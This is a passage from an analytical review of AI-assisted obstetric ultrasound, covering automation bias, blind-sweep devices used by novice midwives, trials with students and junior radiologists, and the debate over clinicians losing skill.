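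There seem to be no published interviews with people who use AI in routine pregnancy scans. *Experiences of using artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2023) covers UK clinicians and other stakeholders, some of them from outside obstetrics, and warns that future tools must not add to workloads or damage patients' trust. The small test session at Rigshospitalet involved live scanning but no clinical decisions.

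*Designing Responsible AI Interfaces in Obstetric Ultrasound* (2024), a Danish master's thesis, combined interviews and focus groups with tests of a prototype for estimating fetal weight, which brings it closer to practical experience than interviews about an imaginary tool. It found problems with how the prototype's minimal screen handled clinical certainty and accountability, and recommended a fuller display with more explanation. Clinicians might prefer such a display, but in the gestational age experiment, explanations did not clearly improve accuracy, and participants became less willing to use AI after trying it.

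### Why attitudes are weak evidence of behaviour

Of the Dutch respondents, 86% wanted to make the final decision, but they could be just as open to automation bias as the rest. A clinician can have the final say and still accept every AI output. In the experiment on atrioventricular septal defects, clinicians made every decision themselves, yet wrong AI labels made them less accurate.

Clinicians may also be unable to report how much the software influences them. A sonographer can remember overruling a flag last week, but she can't easily tell whether she would have judged a heart normal without the software's green tick, because she never makes the same decision twice under the same conditions. Researchers can instead estimate this influence by comparing decisions made with and without AI.

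General questions about AI leave out the circumstances in which clinicians use it. A respondent who finds AI acceptable may be thinking of a clear image and a tool that works. At the end of a late clinic, with a poor view of the heart and an unexpected flag from the tool, what she does may depend more on the time available and the local referral rules than on her opinion of AI.

Smit and colleagues cite a survey by Cè and colleagues (2024), in which most radiologists who did not use AI expected it to increase efficiency, but only a third of those who used it thought it made a decisive contribution. This difference may not mean that using AI disappointed radiologists, because the two groups were different people and a tool can increase efficiency without making a decisive contribution.

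A stronger study would question the same sonographers before they start using a tool and again some months later, and compare their answers with what they did in practice. FRAIYA could do part of this if its researchers linked each sonographer's answers to her own scans, including the outputs she rejected. Sonographers might then answer less frankly if they thought their managers could see the results.

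## Studies of novices, non-specialists and skill

Developers are designing several AI tools for people who have never learned to scan, including some midwives. These tools could bring ultrasound to women who would otherwise go without it, but their users are the people least able to notice an error. They lack the training that lets a sonographer see that the software has misplaced a caliper and move it.

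### How a blind sweep works

In a blind sweep, the operator moves the probe along fixed lines on the abdomen instead of searching for standard planes. Della Ripa, Santos and Walker (2025), in *AI-enabled obstetric point-of-care ultrasound as an emerging technology*, describe a typical prototype:

1. The operator makes three vertical and three horizontal sweeps across the abdomen.
2. After each sweep, the device either moves her on to the next one or asks her to repeat it.
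3. The software analyses the recording and shows the gestational age, the number of fetuses, the position of the fetus and placenta, and the amniotic fluid.

The operator doesn't have to find a plane because the sweeps cut through the fetus in many places, and the software can use the informative frames. Kumari and Meena trace the idea to work in Wolisso, Ethiopia, where software found the fetal head in the sweeps and estimated its circumference. A trained person could check the outline of the head, which isn't possible with models that estimate gestational age directly from the video.

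GHL's *AI-enabled obstetric ultrasound (OBUS)* (2025) describes prototypes that extend the use of blind sweeps to estimating fetal weight, detecting twins and determining which way the fetus is lying.

### Accurate dates from beginners

*AI-enabled device revolutionizes pregnancy care*, from the University of North Carolina (UNC), describes a 2024 study in which researchers from UNC and the University of Zambia found that the method was accurate when beginners used it. They recruited 400 women in early pregnancy in Chapel Hill and Lusaka, according to Health Imaging's *1 day of training with AI makes novice sonographers as accurate as experts in gestational measurements*. Expert sonographers first established each fetus's true age with an early internal scan. Novices with one day's training then made blind sweeps at visits between 14 and 27 weeks.

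The AI estimates were wrong by 3.2 days on average, compared with 3.0 days for specialists' conventional measurements. AuntMinnie's *AI-powered ultrasound tool aids novices in obstetric imaging* also reports that 90.7% of the AI estimates and 92.5% of the specialists' were within seven days of the true gestational age. The method was similarly accurate in both countries and in women with a high body mass index. About one AI estimate in 11 was off by more than a week, and a novice could not have identified which ones from the sweep.

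Kumari and Meena describe a newer study by Willis and colleagues (2026), in which novices made blind sweeps. The average error was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 days in Nairobi. These figures can't be compared directly with the 3.2 days because errors tend to grow as pregnancy advances and the women may have been at different stages. The researchers first had to adapt the model with local data, and a midwife can't tell from the screen whether anyone has done this for her clinic.

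### What midwives and nurses do with the results

Accuracy studies do not show whether a midwife believes the AI's result or changes a woman's care because of it. The few studies from working clinics provide some evidence on this, but they mostly cover whether staff can operate the device.

*Evaluating the Usability and Practicality of AI-Enabled Smartphone-based Obstetric Ultrasound*, a study by Sesay and colleagues, covers 2,315 scans by 81 healthcare providers in Sierra Leone between 2020 and 2023. Of these scans, 83.8% were good enough for remote or AI analysis, but only 59% of the providers reached the target of 80% usable scans. Tutorial videos were strongly associated with better scans. Staff adopted the device easily but lacked comprehensive guidelines, and the clinics needed to connect the findings better with the rest of the woman's care.

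An Ethiopian study, *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven point-of-care ultrasound* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring reliance. Midwives and nurses used a portable device that takes measurements, assesses the amniotic fluid and the fetus's position, and suggests a preliminary diagnosis.

| Scan finding | Women | Referred |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 12 | 12 (100%) |
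| Normal | 96 | 2 (2%) |

The staff therefore followed the findings almost completely. With only 12 abnormal scans, the results are compatible with a true referral rate as low as about 74%. The staff's training also covered when to refer, so they may have been following a rule rather than trusting the AI. Tian and colleagues do not report what doctors found in the referred women, so readers cannot tell whether the referrals were appropriate. The two referrals after normal scans suggest that staff sometimes acted on other information, but the paper gives no reasons for them.

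Tian and colleagues also found that 83% of women who had the AI scan attended at least four antenatal visits, compared with 51% of women who did not have it. That makes them about 1.6 times as likely to attend. The paper says 4.92 times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The women were not randomised, and those who came more often had more chances to get a scan, so the scans may not have caused the extra visits. The study found no significant difference in complications or newborn deaths, but with only 108 women in the AI group it could have missed a large one.

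*A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol, without results, for introducing Butterfly Network's blind-sweep tool at six antenatal clinics in Lusaka Province, Zambia. Midwives, nurses and clinical officers learn to check the fetal heartbeat and make the sweeps. They tell the woman her AI-estimated due date and write it on her antenatal card, which other staff will use later in the pregnancy. Data collection began in June 2024 and was due to last about two years.

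About every four months, the researchers interview staff about how useful and trustworthy they find the tool. They also time the visits and survey the women. None of the listed measures counts how often a midwife disagrees with the AI's date or records what she does about it. One measure of whether clinics are using the tool as intended is whether staff document the result, so a midwife who left a doubtful date off the card would lower her clinic's score.

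### When the midwife doubts the answer

Formally, the midwife still decides how to use the AI's estimate. Suppose a woman believes she is 37 weeks pregnant and the device estimates 33. If she goes into labour that day, the baby is premature by the device's estimate but not by hers, and the right care depends on which is correct.

Repeating the sweeps would help if the midwife had moved the probe carelessly, but not if the error came from the model. The model might underestimate the age of an unusually small fetus every time. Measuring the height of the uterus could mislead her in the same direction, because it also depends on fetal size. The date of the last menstrual period is a more independent check, but 255 of the 706 women in the Ethiopian study (36%) did not know it.

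Della Ripa and colleagues sought the views of 41 midwives, doctors, researchers and others, most of them living in African countries. The participants responded to a description of the prototype and had not used it. In the survey, 70% thought that AI-enabled ultrasound would make clinicians more able and confident to take appropriate decisions, while 85% thought the same of standard portable ultrasound. One participant asked how a midwife would "confirm that this machine has told me the right thing", and some worried about who would be liable if a clinician acted on a wrong output.

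Showing the fetus on the screen might increase trust in the device without making its estimate easier to check. *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Low-Cost Device for Gestational Age Assessment*, a Kenyan study of another AI device, found that people strongly linked seeing the baby and its heartbeat to trusting the device's results. A midwife interviewed by Della Ripa and colleagues expected women to object that they had "not seen you looking for the head". A clear picture of the moving fetus could satisfy these women, but it does not help an untrained person judge whether the fetus is 26 or 30 weeks old.

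Leaving the decision to a midwife means little unless the midwife can get a second opinion from someone who can scan. Before the Zambian pilot, women at its four clinics outside Lusaka district had to go to the district hospital or another provider for any ultrasound. One doctor in the study by Della Ripa and colleagues described the burden of a needless referral to a hospital 70 kilometres away, including transport, further tests and worry. A midwife might sensibly accept a doubtful date rather than impose that on a family.

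Remote review is less disruptive. In the Kenyan service described in *Task sharing for increasing access to obstetric ultrasonography*, nurse-midwives scan women in Nairobi's informal settlements and send the images to sonographers, who review them and write reports. Reviewing every scan takes up scarce specialists' time. Reviewing only the doubtful ones would take less, but a midwife who can't interpret the images may not know when to ask. A clinic could set a rule, such as sending a scan for review whenever the AI's date and the woman's own differ by more than two weeks, and add a random sample to catch unsuspected errors.

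Some developers see the lack of review as an advantage. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, a protocol for research in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, lists among the expected benefits an immediate estimate that needs no expert review or interpretation. Skipping review would allow the tool to spread quickly, but it also removes the person most likely to notice a mistake.

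Teaching midwives to scan is another option. *Feasibility and acceptability of point-of-care ultrasound delivered by midwives* reports that all 40 midwives in a mentoring programme in Malawi felt able to scan independently by the end. Their confidence does not prove their scans were accurate, but this training would give a midwife some basis for questioning an AI result.

### SCAN-AID: plain or explained feedback for students

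Explanations might also help beginners recognise errors, provided that they know enough anatomy to understand them. SCAN-AID (NCT06232187) was designed to test two kinds of AI feedback on medical students with no training in fetal or abdominal ultrasound. According to Copenhagen Academy for Medical Education and Simulation's *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation (scan-AId)*, the plan was to divide 75 students at random into three groups:

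- The control group has a poster showing the standard planes.
- The plain AI group also learns whether an image is a standard plane, a non-standard plane or off the plane altogether.
- The explained AI group gets outlines of the anatomy and a fuller description of the structures in the image.

The entry mentions the poster only for the control group, so the AI groups may not have it. One student from each group scans the same woman, so an awkwardly placed fetus should not put one group at a disadvantage. The researchers compare the students' weight estimates and also look at image quality, mental effort and how easy the AI is to use. Unlike the Danish trial of blood-flow images, SCAN-AID has a group with AI but no explanations, so it can separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI.

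The students scan live but have no clinical decision to make. The women have a body mass index below 30 and no diabetes, which excludes many of the harder scans. Each woman has an expert's estimate of fetal weight from the previous five days. If the students are judged against that estimate, the standard is imperfect, since 30% of the senior doctors' estimates in the Frankfurt study were more than 10% away from the birth weight.

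The trial appears to have no published results. It was due to finish in September 2024, but its status is "unknown" in a copy of the entry from Copenhagen Academy for Medical Education and Simulation, last updated in May 2024. It probably went ahead, because *A comparative study of AI methods for fetal diagnostic accuracy in ultrasound*, the entry for a companion study, refers to the students' allocation in the past tense.

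### Junior radiologists and facial clefts

A Chinese study reports results for less experienced readers and tests whether training with AI improves their performance without it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, developed software to detect gaps in the fetus's lip and palate. It draws boxes around structures such as the upper lip and suggests a diagnosis of normal, cleft lip, or cleft lip and palate.

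Zhang and colleagues had six radiologists, three senior and three junior, read stored images of 3,168 fetuses, 188 of which had a cleft. Only the juniors, who had three years' experience, read the images again with AI, after a break of at least two weeks. The researchers combined each group's answers by majority vote.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors alone | 89.9% | 99.7% |
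| Juniors with AI | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| Seniors alone | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| AI alone | 98.3% | 99.0% |

These sensitivities are averages across the three diagnoses, including normal, so they are not the share of clefts found. Only 18 fetuses had a cleft lip alone, and each one that the readers classified correctly added almost two points to the average. The individual error rates give a clearer picture. They correspond to these numbers of clefts that a radiologist mistook for a normal face:

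| Clefts called normal, out of 188 | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior R4 | 3 | 1 |
| Junior R5 | 2 | 2 |
| Junior R6 | 15 | 3 |

The seniors called four, four and six clefts normal, so two of the three juniors already did better than any senior by this measure. Nearly all of the benefit went to one struggling junior. This is a good reason to offer the tool to such a person, but weak evidence that junior radiologists in general need it.

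The juniors also took 5.3 seconds per case with AI, down from 11.9. They may have worked more efficiently, remembered some of the cases or looked less carefully.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that automation bias was minor because the juniors followed the AI in only 9.8% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI made only about 17 errors, and the three readers followed one or two each. Most of these errors were false alarms on blurred images, so the study hardly tested whether juniors would accept an all-clear when there was a cleft. The paper's definition of reliance is also unclear. It describes "appropriate reliance" as following the AI when it is right, but gives figures of about 1% for readers who were right in more than 99% of cases. The figures may count only cases where readers changed their minds. If so, the 9.8% would leave out errors that the reader and the AI made independently.

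### Training with AI, then taking it away

For the training experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited 24 other physicians: 12 trainees with up to a year's experience and 12 radiologists with one to three years'. They randomised half of each group to traditional training and half to training with AI. In each of four rounds, the participants studied 20 cases with the correct diagnoses, and those training with AI also saw the software's boxes and suggestions. All participants then diagnosed 300 cases without AI, of which 200 were the same in every round and 100 were new.

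| Average accuracy without AI | Traditional training | Training with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, repeated cases, first examination | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Trainees, repeated cases, fourth examination | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Trainees, new cases, all examinations | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Radiologists, repeated cases, first examination | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| Radiologists, repeated cases, fourth examination | 96.3% | 97.8% |
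| Radiologists, new cases, all examinations | 95.8% | 97.1% |

The trainees who learned with AI started ahead, but the others had caught up by the fourth examination. On the new cases in that examination, the traditionally trained group was slightly more accurate (89.9% against 88.8%). AI may have helped the trainees learn faster without making them more accurate in the end. The radiologists kept a small lead of about one more correct diagnosis per 100 new cases (p = 0.01). Each subgroup had six people, so one unusually good or bad participant could noticeably change these averages.

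It's also unclear whether the AI itself was responsible for the benefit. Radiologists had already drawn boxes around the relevant structures in the image set that supplied the training cases, but no group of participants trained with those boxes. If human annotations had worked equally well, that would suggest beginners benefit from being shown where to look, whether by AI or by a person. The experiment does show that a few short sessions with AI need not make people dependent on it, at least when they learn the correct answer each time. Clinicians may not learn the correct answer until months later, if at all.

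### The argument that automation erodes skill

In their Danish Medical Journal review of automation, Fournel and colleagues argue that clinicians will lose any skill they stop practising. They first rank the reasons developers give for automating work in obstetrics, from most to least legitimate.

| Reason for automation | Assessment by Fournel and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Better screening and risk prediction | The most legitimate reason, for example refining the cervical length that signals a risk of preterm birth |
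| Training clinicians | Particularly desirable, because it strengthens expertise instead of replacing it |
| Finding information in records | A gain if clinicians do not become dependent on it; AI summaries may contain invented facts |
| Saving time | Some slow tasks may be how clinicians develop their skills |
| Replacing trained clinicians | Developers justify this by citing a global shortage of experts |
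| Machines are inherently better than people | Such claims often lack context and evidence, and may discourage students and lower doctors' morale |

Their objection to the last reason is persuasive. They describe a paper that called the variation in fetal measurements "high" when the study it cited had found differences of 3 to 6%. They rank replacing clinicians near the bottom but otherwise say much less against it.

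Fournel and colleagues offer psychological reasons why clinicians may put in less effort when working with a machine. People tend to work less hard when they think somebody else shares the task, to choose the easiest route to a result, and to lose concentration when mistakes seem to have no consequences. The reviewers therefore want the clinician to do the work and the computer to flag any mistakes it detects, and they reject the common ideal of a sonographer who supervises the software and steps in when it fails. A completeness check that points out a missing heart view fits the reviewers' preferred model better than software that captures all the views itself.

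Most of the reviewers' evidence on long-term loss of skill comes from outside medicine. In flight simulators, automation reduced pilots' ability to make complex decisions, and pilots reported more mind-wandering as automation increased. Another study found less brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but low activity during an assisted task does not show that someone has lost the ability to do it alone. The reviewers also cite a strong negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking among more than 600 people, which could equally mean that people less inclined to think critically use AI more.

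Martin Tolsgaard co-wrote both the review and the growth-scan study by Bashir and colleagues, and he is also a contact for SCAN-AID. The review's warning is therefore a case for designing AI tools differently rather than abandoning them.

Midwives who have never scanned could lose different skills. A funder interviewed by Della Ripa and colleagues feared that midwives would lose the ability to feel the fetus's position and size with their hands, and would be unable to assess either when the machine broke. Those skills are also useful when the machine is working, because a midwife who can feel that the fetus is head down has an independent check on an AI that reports it as breech.

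### Replies to the argument

Defenders of automation can point out that clinicians' skill already varies. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which detection rates for facial clefts ranged from 9% to 88%, depending largely on experience. Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if clinicians using AI still find more abnormalities than they did without it.

Suppose that a sonographer detects 60% of defects on her own and 75% with AI, and that after some years her unaided rate drops to 50%. If AI is unavailable for a share f of her scans, her average detection rate is:

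75 × (1 − f) + 50 × f = 75 − 25f

This stays above the original 60% as long as f is below 0.6, so AI would have to be unavailable for most of her scans before she did worse than at the start. These figures are invented, and they assume that she knows when the AI is not working. It is more dangerous when the software is running but wrong, because a less skilled sonographer is less likely to notice the error. Her rate with AI would then decline too.

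The shortage of staff is a stronger argument for using these devices in Zambia than in Denmark. If no sonographer is available, a midwife with a blind-sweep device does not replace anyone, so it makes sense to compare her scan with no scan. But the device could become a reason not to train sonographers. One person interviewed by Della Ripa and colleagues expected conflict between professions if anybody could scan, and others wanted midwives to learn conventional ultrasound before using AI.

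Fournel and colleagues themselves support using AI for teaching. They cite research in which trainees who used an automated system needed fewer rounds of training to meet the quality requirements for prenatal screening. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Such trials measure short-term learning, so they do not address the concern about years of routine use.

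### How to measure lost scanning skill

Fournel and colleagues cite no study that measured sonographers' scanning skill after prolonged use of AI. PROMETHEUS and the facial cleft study did not measure this, and SCAN-AID's stated aims do not include it. Loss of skill from AI use in obstetric ultrasound is therefore plausible but not established.

A study could establish whether using AI affects sonographers' unaided skill by testing them without AI at the start, randomising clinics to use AI or not for at least a year, and then testing everyone again with the software switched off. The clinics without AI are essential for comparison because skills also change with experience, staffing and equipment. Randomising women instead of clinics would work less well. FRAIYA assigns women to standard or AI-assisted scans, so if the same sonographers perform both, they will keep practising manual scanning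 throughout the trial.

The tests would have to cover separate skills, because a tool may affect one and not another. Sonographers using the software in PROMETHEUS still moved the probe but no longer placed calipers. A sonographer who performs 375 anomaly scans a year, with four measurements in each, would make 1,500 fewer measurements by hand each year. Her biometry might deteriorate long before her ability to find the four-chamber view. Experts who did not know which clinics used AI could judge her images and repeat her measurements.

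Recognising rare defects would need a separate test, because a sonographer may see only about one severe heart defect a year. Researchers could use stored videos or a simulator for that test and live scans for other skills. They should also follow trainees separately, because someone who starts with AI may never acquire a skill that an experienced colleague had and lost. A final test after a few weeks of manual scanning would show how quickly the skill returns. A hospital could use the result to judge whether occasional practice without AI is enough.
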